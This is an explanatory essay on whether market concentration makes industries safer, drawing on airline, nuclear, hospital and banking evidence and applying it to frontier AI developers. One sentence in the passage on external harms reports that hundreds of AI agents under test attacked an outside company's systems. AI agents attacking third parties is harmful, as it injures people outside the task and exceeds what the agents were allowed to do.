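# Market concentration and safety: evidence from airlines, nuclear power, medicine and banking, and what it implies for frontier AI

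## What counts as concentration and what counts as safety

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales or capacity. Economists have studied for decades whether it makes an industry safer or more dangerous, using evidence from airline accidents, nuclear plant operations, hospital deaths, drug manufacturing and bank failures. The question now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because people disagree about whether the companies that build them should compete less.

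Some people want frontier AI to have fewer developers, or developers that coordinate, so that none has to rush. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work until safety research catches up, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. Others argue that such restraint protects the leading firms and removes the rivals that keep them in check. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes that case on behalf of newcomers, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

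"Less competition" can mean higher concentration or weaker rivalry, and either can happen without the other. If five developers agreed to slow down, rivalry would weaken, but concentration would stay the same as long as their market shares did. If two of the five merged, concentration would rise, but the four remaining developers might race as hard as ever.

### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

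HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. If four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, the HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. If the two smaller firms then merge and keep all their customers, the shares become 30, 30 and 40, and the HHI rises to 900 + 900 + 1,600 = 3,400. In general, when firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, which here is 2 × 20 × 20 = 800. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so one firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while forty firms with 1 percent each add 40 in total.

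US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated", and the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that level and adds more than 100 points. The merger in the example would easily trigger this presumption. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, with an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but the agencies returned to the older 1,800 in 2023. A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, so it was below the threshold in 2015 and is above it now, even if the market hasn't changed. The thresholds indicate a risk to competition and don't measure safety.

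A bigger difficulty is deciding where the market begins and ends, and US airlines show how much depends on it. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics puts the domestic shares for August 2025 to July 2026 at 17.9 percent for Delta, 17.7 for American, 17.2 for United and 17.1 for Southwest, with a string of smaller carriers behind them. Squaring and adding these gives a national HHI of roughly 1,320 to 1,330, comfortably below 1,800. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because the bureau lists regional carriers such as SkyWest separately, although they fly largely on behalf of the big airlines.)

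Travellers buy tickets between particular cities, so GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, measures concentration by route rather than nationally. It counts "effective competitors", airlines that carry at least 5 percent of a route's passengers. The busiest routes had an average of 4.64 in 2024. A route with that many competitors of equal size would have an HHI of about 2,150, so even the busiest routes are highly concentrated by the agencies' standard.

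GAO sorted routes by traffic into five groups with equal numbers of passengers. In 2024 the busiest group had 55 routes and the quietest had 10,526.

| Routes, by traffic | Effective competitors, 2007 | Effective competitors, 2022 | Change in HHI, 2007–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest fifth | 3.99 | 4.58 | −8% |
| Second fifth | 2.99 | 3.66 | −12% |
| Middle fifth | 2.94 | 3.12 | −4% |
| Fourth fifth | 3.35 | 3.00 | +8% |
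| Quietest fifth | 3.37 | 2.88 | +5% |

So the busier routes became less concentrated and the quieter ones more so. Concentration changed little between 2022 and 2024, when GAO's data end. Spirit Airlines, one of the low-fare carriers that helped reduce concentration on busy routes, stopped flying in May 2026, so these figures do not reflect its exit.

The route is the right unit for studying fares, but it may not be for studying accidents. An airline trains its pilots and maintains its aircraft as one company, so its mechanics probably don't work more carefully on planes bound for a route with more competition. Researchers who study safety therefore often compare whole firms, and their results aren't directly comparable with results about routes.

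### Five meanings of market structure

Even with the boundary settled, studies that seem to be about "competition" have varied at least five different things.

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms. From 2008 to 2013, eight US airlines merged into four, and according to GAO the country now has fewer major airlines than at any time since Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Yet the busiest routes gained competitors over roughly the same years, because ultra-low-cost airlines entered more than half of them. A researcher could therefore conclude that competition fell or rose, depending on whether they counted airlines nationally or on those routes.

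Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost without losing most of its customers. Economists often infer it from concentration, but that inference can be wrong. Concentration rose on the two quieter groups of routes, yet average fares there fell by about 18 percent after inflation between 2007 and 2024, more than on the busy routes. Meanwhile, most of the airlines GAO examined had higher costs per seat-mile. Lower fares despite higher costs are hard to reconcile with growing market power, though the fare figures may overstate the drop because airlines now charge separately for things the ticket used to include, and GAO could add back only some of those fees. Two airlines alone on a route may also compete harder than five would, for instance when one thinks it can drive the other out.

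Profitability is also distinct from concentration. From 2022 to 2024, Delta earned net margins of about 3 to 8 percent of revenue, while Spirit lost between 8 and 25 percent in the same industry and under the same rules. Profit can also come from sources other than power over fares. Delta took in more than $8 billion in 2025 from its credit card partnership with American Express. US airlines lost billions of dollars in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic emptied their planes, not because concentration changed. A finding that poorer airlines have more accidents would therefore link safety to airlines' finances, which may or may not be related to the number of rivals.

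A market can be open to new firms and still have few of them. Deregulation let airlines choose their routes, and the number of major airlines has since fallen to its lowest level of the deregulated era. Where entry is easy, a dominant firm may behave well because a newcomer could appear. But legal freedom to enter doesn't by itself make entry easy. One airline told GAO that when it entered a route, a large incumbent raised its capacity there by 178 percent over two years, and the newcomer left.

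Finally, concentration can mean the number of plants, routes or hospitals that one owner runs. An owner can grow very large without removing a rival from any market, by buying businesses in places where it had none. The merger of United and Continental created one of the country's largest airlines, but the study of its fares that GAO rates most highly covered just nine nonstop routes that both had flown. Owning many sites matters for safety because the owner can spread experience, or a bad practice, from one to another. It can also harm competition. Airlines that meet on many routes can retaliate against each other in many places, and the studies GAO reviewed found higher fares or worse service where such contact increased.

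### What safety studies count

Safety is no easier to define. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, point out that people treat safety as a single quantity, although accidents range from a dented wing to the loss of everyone on board. They suggest a rough summary, the expected economic loss per trip, which is the sum of each kind of accident's cost multiplied by its probability. Hardly any study has the data to calculate this, so researchers count what somebody has recorded.

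Fatal accidents are the most serious and the hardest to hide, but they are few. Counting all accidents gives larger numbers. In US aviation, an accident involves a death, a serious injury or severe structural damage to the aircraft. Incidents are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Moses and Savage give the example of an aircraft that collides with a baggage cart. Incidents are more common than accidents, but the data are worse because airlines report incidents themselves and follow different procedures. The airline with the most recorded incidents may therefore be the one whose staff report them most honestly.

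Rule violations have a similar weakness, since their number depends on how many inspectors there are and how strict they are. They also reflect precautions rather than harm, and the two can move in different directions. After 1978, US airline accident rates continued to fall, while safety organisations and government agencies reported less experienced pilots and other signs of weaker precautions. Moses and Savage think these findings are not necessarily contradictory, because newer jets needed less maintenance and airlines may have spent inefficiently on safety under the old regulation. But they also consider a hypothetical case in which deregulation led to more engine shutdowns and near collisions but no more crashes. Flying would then have become less safe without causing more deaths.

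Hospital studies measure safety by patient deaths, which depend heavily on how ill the patients were on arrival, so a hospital known for taking difficult cases can look dangerous unless researchers adjust for this. Drug studies often count recalls. A recall is evidence that a product was defective, but also that somebody found the defect and acted. A fall in recalls could therefore mean that manufacturers are making fewer defective products or that they are disclosing fewer of the defects they find.

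The airline merger studies that GAO collected under "service quality" measured outcomes such as delays and cancellations, not safety. One of them found that average delays grew by 25 percent when a market went from three competitors to two. Longer delays don't show that flying became more dangerous, and some delays result from caution, as when an airline holds a flight for a repair.

It also matters who is harmed. Passengers who distrust an airline can, in principle, choose another, so competition for customers might reward safety. But passengers' choices will not protect people who live under the flight path, who have no such choice themselves. They face an external harm, meaning one that falls on people who are neither customers nor employees of the firm, as do people living downwind of a reactor. AI agents have already caused a harm of this kind. In July 2026, as Holland & Knight recount,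 hundreds of agents under test at OpenAI attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Evidence that competition protects customers does not automatically extend to external harms.

Finally, a steady run of small harms and a rare disaster can have the same average cost. Imagine one industry with a thousand accidents a year at $1 million each, and another with a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion catastrophe. Both lose $1 billion a year on average. But the second would have no accidents in about nine decades out of ten, so it would look perfectly safe in most studies. Much of the evidence on market structure has this limitation because it relies on accident counts.

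### Three ways to look for an effect

Even after a researcher has chosen measures of market structure and safety, comparing concentrated industries with fragmented ones would be of little use, because industries such as airlines and banking differ in many other ways. Three research designs recur in the literature, and each makes the comparison fairer in a different way.

A panel regression uses a table with one row for each firm in each year. The researcher fits an equation of this kind:

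accident rate = firm's own constant + constant for the year + *b* × market measure + other known factors + unexplained remainder

The firm's constant absorbs its lasting characteristics, such as an airline's regular flights into mountain airports. The year's constant absorbs whatever affected every firm, such as better radar. The coefficient *b* then measures how much a firm's accidents rise in years when, say, its profits are lower than usual. This link may not be causal, since a new chief executive might reduce both profits and training. Accidents can also lower profits.

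Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in firms or places affected by an event, such as a merger, with changes in those that were not. Suppose two airlines merge and their incidents fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 flights, while incidents at airlines that did not merge fall from 10 to 7 over the same period. The merged airline improved by 2 and the others by 3, so the estimated effect of the merger is one extra incident per 100,000 flights. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the merger. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the merger, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

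Finding a comparison group that a merger didn't affect is often hard. Routes that neither United nor Continental flew are an imperfect comparison for their 2010 merger, because Delta flew some of them and had itself merged with Northwest two years before. GAO observes that by 2016 all four of the largest airlines had merged within the previous decade, which left hardly any clean comparison. The choice of start date can also distort the results. Two studies found that fares rose as soon as United and Continental announced their plan, so a researcher who starts the "after" period later will count some of the increase in the "before" period and understate the effect.

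The design also measures something narrower than readers tend to assume. It estimates the effect of a merger on particular routes over a few years. The three fare studies that GAO considers strongest found increases of 1 to 8 percent on routes where a merger removed a competitor. GAO's own figures show that average fares were 15 percent lower in 2024 than in 2007. This doesn't contradict the studies, because the average reflects everything that happened to the industry, including the arrival of low-fare airlines.

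The third design, the instrumental variable, is for cases where another factor may affect both market structure and safety. For example, if new airlines avoided airports with dangerous approaches, those airports would have few competitors and many accidents, though neither caused the other. Researchers need something that changes the number of competitors and has no other connection with safety. A lottery for take-off slots would be ideal. Suppose airports that won the lottery had an average of 0.5 more competitors and 2 fewer incidents per 100,000 flights than airports that lost. The implied effect of one more competitor would be 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 fewer incidents per 100,000 flights.

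Market structure is rarely assigned by lottery, so researchers look for accidents of geography or law that work like one. Such an accident, called an instrument, must change market structure substantially, which researchers can check in the data. It must also affect safety only through market structure, which they have to defend mostly by argument. For example, if extra airport slots brought in competitors but also crowded the runways, researchers would wrongly attribute to competition some of the effect of traffic on incidents.

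## Why theory predicts effects in both directions

Economic theory offers at least six mechanisms by which market concentration could affect safety. Some tend to make an industry safer when it has few firms and others when it has many, but most can work in either direction depending on facts about the industry.

### The marginal customer

Suppose customers can judge how safe a product is and one firm supplies them all. An airline with a monopoly on a route is considering a safety improvement that would cost $10 per passenger. It charges everyone the same fare, so the amount it can recover depends on the marginal passenger, who is only just willing to fly. If that passenger values the improvement at $6, the airline can raise the fare by $6 without losing anyone. That would leave $4 of the cost per passenger uncovered, so the airline doesn't make the improvement. But if passengers value it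 at $15 on average, the benefit exceeds the cost by $5 per passenger, and a planner who cared about the total benefit would make the improvement.

The error can also go the other way. If the marginal passengers are nervous flyers who would pay $14 for the improvement, while the average passenger would pay $8, the airline spends $10 on something worth $8. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributes the problem to prices, which don't reflect how much quality matters to the customers who would buy anyway. A regulator who wants to correct the monopolist needs to know the average valuation, but can't learn it from the market either.

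The example holds the number of passengers fixed, but a monopolist will usually also charge more and carry fewer people, which changes who the marginal passenger is. The direction of the effect on safety therefore depends on whether the customers closest to leaving care more or less about safety than the rest, and for airlines nobody seems to know. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, a survey of the theory, knew of no study that had measured how much passengers differ in the value they place on safety.

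### Reputation

Customers often can't judge safety before they buy. A firm can therefore cut safety spending, charge the same price and keep the savings until somebody notices, but it risks losing future business.

Let *s* be the saving per period from cutting safety, *q* the added chance per period that customers find out and leave for good, *m* the firm's profit margin per period, and *r* the interest rate per period. If the firm keeps its customers, its profits from the next period onwards are worth

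m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + … = m/r

today. Cutting safety for one period gains *s* and, with probability *q*, loses *m/r*. The firm therefore stays safe only if

s ≤ q × m/r

A firm that planned to cut safety permanently would face the same condition, because the extra savings and the extra risk of discovery grow in proportion.

Put differently, the margin must be at least *r* × *s*/*q*. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives a price premium of the same form. He gives safety features as an example of something customers may not notice even after buying the product.

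With *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.05, a firm with a 10 percent chance of discovery needs a margin of only 0.5 to stay safe. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it needs a margin of 50. A margin of 10, twenty times what the firm needs in the first case, is only a fifth of what it needs in the second. Even high margins therefore give firms only a weak incentive to prevent rare accidents. Delayed discovery also raises the required margin. If customers are certain to find out but take ten years instead of one, the required margin in Shapiro's model rises from 0.05 to about 0.63.

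Safety rules can partly replace high margins. If inspectors would prevent nine tenths of the cut, *s* falls to 0.1, and the margin needed at a 0.1 percent chance of discovery falls from 50 to 5.

Market power raises margins, but markets with many firms can also sustain margins high enough to discourage cheating on quality. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that all customers hear at once about any firm that cheats. Even so, firms in their model cheat if the price only just covers costs that they could recover by leaving the industry. A price high enough to keep them honest attracts new firms. These firms can't win customers by charging less, because customers take a lower price as a sign of poor quality. They compete instead by spending on things such as advertising and expensive signs, which would be worthless if they lost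 their reputation. This spending uses up the excess profit, but each sale still brings in more than it costs to produce, so a firm loses by driving customers away. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, also finds that a competitive market can sustain a price equal to average cost but above the cost of one more unit.

Concentration can even weaken the reputational incentive for safety, because customers can leave only if they have an acceptable alternative. Suppose a merger doubles a firm's margin from 1 to 2 but leaves only 40 percent of its customers with such an alternative. If customers found out about a safety cut, the firm would lose 0.8 per period, compared with 1 before the merger, when all of them could leave. Even airlines with rivals have usually lost passengers for at most a few months after a crash, according to the studies that Savage reviews.

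Size has some advantages too. Klein and Leffler note that a customer's friends and relatives are more likely to have bought from a large firm, and so to have useful information about it. Rasmusen shows that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use its reputation to credibly promise high quality in its other products, at a lower price than competitive firms would need to charge.

All of this assumes the firm has a future to protect. Klein and Leffler argue that if everybody knows when a firm will close, no margin is high enough to keep it honest in its final period. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for high quality in that period. The period before it then becomes the last in which the firm could sell high quality, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to each earlier period in turn. Reputation can still keep the firm honest if the end date is uncertain.

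Savage describes a practical version of this, in which an airline near bankruptcy spends less on prevention now and expects bankruptcy to protect it from the cost of later crashes. The airline can do this for some time, because even a very careless airline may go several years without a visibly higher crash rate. In the model in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality* (Panzar and Savage, 2011), some firms with good reputations cheat when their costs rise unexpectedly. Competition can therefore reduce safety by pushing firms close to failure, even if customers have plenty of alternatives.

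### Limited liability

Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it causes, including external harm. But under limited liability, the owners lose at most what they put into the firm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this weakens the incentive to take care. A firm with assets of 10 that could do harm of 100 takes care as if the harm were 10, because it would lose 10 either way.

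Let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident, and *L* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. A firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* if it cares only about its average loss. Suppose *L* is 100 and *p*(*x*) = 0.25/(1 + *x*), so the chance of an accident is 25 percent with no spending on care and falls as spending rises.

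| Firm's assets | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 15.8% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 4 | 5% |

The firm with assets of 10 is about three times as likely to have an accident as the firm that can pay in full, and the poorest firm takes no care. Limited liability also affects which risks firms take on. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility might not have built the plant if it had to bear all of those losses.

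The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If the law required a firm to spend 4 on care, any firm with assets above 25 would comply, because complying would cost it less than spending too little and risking its assets. This makes the problem smaller, as long as courts can tell what proper care is and whether the firm took it.

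On this argument, a few rich firms should be safer than many poor ones. If ten operators that each had one dangerous plant and assets of 10 merged into one firm, an accident at any plant would put all their assets at risk, and spending on care would rise from 0.58 per plant towards 4. *Civil Liability, Safety and Nuclear Parks* (Mondello, 2011) compares one operator running several nuclear plants with a separate operator for each. The single operator has lower safety costs when the regulator exercises strong control, though the terms of its insurance can weaken that result.

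A merger doesn't give a firm more reason to be careful if it increases the possible harm as fast as the assets. A firm with assets of 100 that does harm of 1,000 bears only a tenth of the loss, the same share as a firm with assets of 10 that does harm of 100. A rich company may also put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. But expected future profits can work much like assets, since owners lose them too if the firm fails. Economists call the value of these profits to a bank its charter value.

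Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Governments can require them to insure or to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, finds that such requirements may keep out some firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it cannot. For instance, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well the plant trains its operators.

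### Fixed prices

Before 1978 the US government controlled air fares. Suppose it sets a fare of $200 on a route where carrying one more passenger costs $150. An airline earns $50 on each passenger it wins from a rival. It can't win passengers by cutting the fare, so it will spend up to $50 per passenger on making its service more attractive. A monopolist has less reason to do this, because it can only attract people who would otherwise have stayed at home or travelled another way. Moses and Savage cite the economist Alfred Kahn's view that regulation in this period led to excessive quality, with more frequent flights than passengers would have wanted to pay for.

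Whether airlines spend any of that money on safety depends on what passengers can see. Passengers can compare timetables, legroom and meals, but Savage points out that even professionals struggle to know an airline's underlying chance of a crash. Competition could therefore lead airlines to improve their meals without improving maintenance.

Standard models predict that if passengers could see how safe each airline was, two airlines charging the same fixed fare would both offer a level of safety near the middle of what passengers want. If the airlines could set their own fares, one would offer more safety at a higher fare and the other less safety at a lower fare, so that they competed less directly on price. Yet mainstream US airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Savage's main explanation is that passengers wouldn't notice the extra safety and so wouldn't pay for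 it.

Even if passengers noticed nothing, airlines would still have some reason to prevent crashes, because crashes are expensive. Let *S* be the chance that a flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) the cost of prevention per flight, and *D* what a crash costs the airline in damage, compensation and lost business. The expected cost of safety per flight is

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

An airline's combined cost of prevention and crashes is lowest at the level of safety where a small increase costs as much as it saves (*e*′(*S*) = *D*). An airline that fell below this level would lose more from crashes than it saved on prevention. But *D* includes only what the airline itself pays, so limited liability lowers this level. In practice airlines appear to be well above it, and Savage suggests that passengers can at least recognise a notoriously dangerous airline, even if they can't rank the ordinary ones.

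### Races

In a race, much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, so the time that safety work takes matters as well as the money. Suppose a firm could release its product today and win, or test it for another month. If winning is worth *W* more than coming second, and the chance that a rival finishes during that month is *h*, the delay reduces the firm's expected reward by *h* × *W*. The firm will run the tests only if it expects them to save it at least that much.

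Let *W* be 1,000. With one rival that has a 2 percent chance of finishing within the month, the expected loss from the delay is 20. With four such rivals, all independent, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8 percent, and the expected loss is 78. More competitors therefore increase the expected loss from caution. But a single rival with a 10 percent chance would raise it to 100, so two closely matched firms may compromise more on safety than five that are far apart. A merger between two laggards would do little to reduce the pressure on the leader, and would increase it if the merged firm became a serious challenger.

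Calls for fewer or better-coordinated AI developers rest on this mechanism. It is weaker where the runner-up also does well, since *W* is then small, or where the winner would lose the prize if it had an accident. Reputation may offer little protection in a race, because a firm that expects to go out of business if it loses is much like Klein and Leffler's firm in its final period, which has no later sales to protect.

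### The number of risk-takers

The number of firms can matter even if it has no effect on how careful each one is. If five firms each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 percent

With a single firm, the risk would be 1 percent, so that firm would have to be almost five times as dangerous as each of the five firms before the public was worse off.

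The calculation assumes that each firm adds its own risk. That is plausible if each runs a separate laboratory that handles the same dangerous virus. It is less plausible for airlines, where risk depends mostly on the number of flights. Five airlines sharing a million flights would not necessarily crash more often than one airline flying them all. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If all five firms relied on the same faulty component, they might fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster could be close to 1 percent, though the disaster would be larger.

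Firms also differ in how risky they are. Savage argues that new airlines may unintentionally spend too little on prevention because they lack experience and the link between precautions and crashes is hard to work out. If one of the five firms were a newcomer with a 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would rise to 8.7 percent.

Relying on a single firm has its own dangers. A regulator that oversees five firms can see that one has twice as many incidents as the others and ask why, but with only one firm it has no such comparison. Unhappy customers can't switch to a rival, and no one else can supply them if the firm has to stop work for repairs. If each supplier is out of action 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a market with two suppliers has nothing to sell 1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a market with one. A regulator may therefore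 hesitate to shut down the only supplier, even when it has good reason to.

### Opposing effects at the same time

Several of these mechanisms usually operate together. A merger can give a firm higher margins and more assets to lose, which encourage care, while also leaving its customers with no alternative supplier and its regulator with fewer firms to compare. Theory can predict the direction of each effect under given conditions, but not which effect is larger in a particular industry.

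| Mechanism | What higher concentration does to safety | Observable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal customer | Raises or lowers it | Whether the customers closest to leaving value safety more or less than the average customer |
| Reputation | Raises it through higher margins, lowers it if customers lose their alternatives | How likely customers are to learn of a safety cut, how soon, and how many can switch |
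| Limited liability | Raises it if assets grow faster than the possible harm | Firms' assets and insurance compared with the worst harm they could do |
| Fixed prices | Lowers it if buyers can see safety, otherwise has no clear effect | Whether the fixed price is above cost and whether buyers can compare safety |
| Race | Raises it if the remaining rivals are further apart, lowers it if they are closer | The leader's head start and the reward for coming second |
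| Number of risk-takers | Leaves fewer sources of disaster, but also fewer comparisons and alternative suppliers | Whether risk comes with each firm or with each unit of output, and whether failures share a cause |

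## How much rare accidents can reveal

Theory doesn't settle whether market concentration makes an industry more or less safe, so researchers have to look at what happened. But the accidents people most want to prevent are also the rarest, and many years of records may contain only a few. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's history of nuclear risk, the first fifteen years of commercial nuclear power passed without a major accident. The industry therefore had no failure rate from which to predict one.

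### Counting rare events

Researchers often describe accident counts with the Poisson model, which assumes that accidents happen independently of each other. If the expected number in a year is μ, the chance of exactly *k* accidents is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used this model to study whether the finances of 35 large US airlines affected their safety between 1957 and 1986. The average was 0.165 fatal accidents per airline per year. An airline with that average would have no fatal accidents in 85 percent of years, and one twice as dangerous would have none in 72 percent. Even over five years, the safer airline would have a 44 percent chance of no fatal accidents and the more dangerous one a 19 percent chance.

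A record with no accidents is also consistent with a surprisingly high risk. If each trial has a small chance *p* of an accident, the chance of none in *n* trials is about e^(−np), which is 5 percent when *np* is 3. After *n* trials without an accident, the upper limit on the risk at 95 percent confidence is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An airline that completes 300,000 flights without an accident could therefore still have a true accident rate as high as 10 per million flights. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 3 accidents of all kinds per million flights between 1980 and 1986, so such an airline could have three times the average rate. If a country's reactors run for ten years without a meltdown, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one meltdown every three years.

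### How large a study needs to be

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose researchers compare two groups of airlines, each observed for *n* carrier-years, with true accident rates λ₁ and λ₂. Under the Poisson model, the standard error of the difference between their average counts is √((λ₁ + λ₂)/*n*). The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

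n = 2.80² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

A 20 percent fall in fatal accidents would take the rate from 0.165 to 0.132 per carrier-year. Detecting that fall would require 7.84 × 0.297 / 0.033², or about 2,140, carrier-years in each group. Accidents of all kinds were more common, averaging 1.348 per carrier-year, so detecting the same percentage fall would require only about 260.

| Fall in the accident rate | Carrier-years per group, fatal accidents | Carrier-years per group, all accidents |
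|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,030 | 1,110 |
| 20% | 2,140 | 260 |
| 50% | 285 | 35 |

Rose had 726 carrier-years of data. If she had split them into two equal groups, she would have had only about a 21 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in fatal accidents. The observed fall would have had to be at least 34 percent to be statistically significant, so any significant fall she found would have greatly overstated the real one.

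These figures assume that every carrier-year contains the same number of equally risky flights, but airlines differ in size and in where they fly. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, whereas the variance of all accidents in Rose's sample was about 2.8 times the mean. If researchers could explain none of the extra variation, they would need about 730 carrier-years per group instead of 260. After accounting for the number of flights, their average length, the year and other factors, Rose finds no sign of excess variance.

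To detect a 20 percent fall in the accident rate, researchers need enough data to expect about 350 accidents in the group with the higher rate, whatever that rate is. They therefore need more data as an industry becomes safer. If fatal accidents became 95 percent rarer, they would need twenty times as many carrier-years, or about 43,000 per group.

A study with low statistical power can find no difference in safety even when one exists. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel, 1979) found that the fatal accident records of 18 US airlines differed by less than would be expected from chance alone. The airlines may have been equally safe, but the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among 40 international airlines, it did find significant differences, with large airlines from "Westernized" countries safer than most from Latin America, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.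 Fatal accidents can therefore reveal large differences in safety, but any effect of market structure may be much smaller.

### One industry, one change

Rose could compare airlines because their profits differed, but a change that affects the whole industry doesn't allow such a comparison. Congress deregulated US airlines only once, in 1978. Data from ten million flights before and ten million after would give precise accident rates for both periods, but researchers would still have only one comparison.

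Flying was also becoming safer for other reasons. In one of Rose's models, the accident rate falls by about 7 percent a year, which would halve it in ten years. If deregulation had permanently raised the rate by 20 percent, three years of that trend would have offset the increase. Anyone who simply compared accident rates before and after deregulation would then have wrongly concluded that it made flying safer.

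A panel regression doesn't solve this problem, because its constants for each year also absorb the industry's national HHI. To estimate the effect of national concentration, a researcher has to replace those constants with an assumed trend, such as a steady percentage fall. Any departure from that trend may then look like an effect of concentration. Industries with many local markets, such as hospital care, offer better evidence because mergers happen in different years in different cities.

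### Regressions on the HHI

The HHI changes every year, so it provides many observations where deregulation provides one, but these don't necessarily reveal what concentration causes. Economists have often regressed prices on the HHI. *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* (Miller, Berry and colleagues, including Rose, 2022) argues that these regressions don't reveal a causal effect. Demand, costs and other underlying conditions determine both the price and the HHI, so the two can move together without either causing the other. The paper adds that economic theory is still consistent with presuming harm from a merger that makes a concentrated market more concentrated.

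The same objection applies to accidents. Suppose two airlines each have half of a market, for an HHI of 5,000. One improves its maintenance, has fewer breakdowns and attracts customers until it holds 70 percent. The HHI rises to 5,800 and accidents fall, but better maintenance caused both. Suppose instead that one airline has a crash and loses customers until it holds 30 percent. The HHI again rises to 5,800, but because of an accident. A regression that pools such cases can't measure how a merger would affect safety.

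*Aviation Economics*, Sleiman's 2021 doctoral dissertation, relates passenger injuries in US airline accidents from 1995 to 2018 to the inverse of the HHI. Sleiman concludes that a less competitive industry is safer, and recommends more safety audits partly because they would make it harder for new airlines to enter. But US airlines consolidated during those years, and Sleiman attributes most of the long-run improvement in safety to technology. The dissertation also measures injuries among people who were already in an accident, so it could miss a rise in the number of accidents. Airlines may reinvest some of their excess profits in safety, as Sleiman suggests, but testing this would require evidence on profits and safety spending as well as concentration.

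### Substitutes for accidents

Researchers can get around the shortage of accidents by counting more common events, such as incidents. The airlines in Rose's study reported 87 incidents per million flights between 1981 and 1986, about 29 times their accident rate. To detect a 20 percent fall in the rate, a study would need about 118 million flights per group if it counted accidents, but only about 4 million if it counted incidents.

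Under-reporting does little harm if every airline reports the same fraction of its incidents, because the percentage differences between airlines stay the same. But a change in market structure may also change reporting. Suppose two airlines have 100 incidents each, and one reports 50 while the other reports 90. If they merge and adopt the better reporting system, the number of reported incidents rises from 140 to 180, an apparent increase of 29 percent with no change in safety.

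Rose found signs of distorted reporting in airline incident data. In the mid-1980s, new air traffic control software began to report automatically when aircraft flew too close together, and the number of recorded near collisions seemed to rise for that reason alone. International flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the reported incidents she would have expected on comparable domestic flights, even though operating abroad was associated with more accidents. She suspects that airlines failed to report many incidents abroad. But longer flights were associated with both more incidents and more accidents, so incident counts do contain some information about accident risk.

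Changes in government policy can distort counts of rule violations. An executive order directs the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". If violations fell afterwards, the new rules might be the reason. Inspection ratings can also be too coarse to distinguish operators. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 US reactors in the highest performance category for 2025.

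Equipment failures are easier to define, since a backup generator either starts or doesn't. But a disaster usually requires several failures at once. If a plant has two generators that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both will fail about once in 925 attempts. That makes losing both almost eleven times as likely, even though each generator still fails once in 100 attempts.

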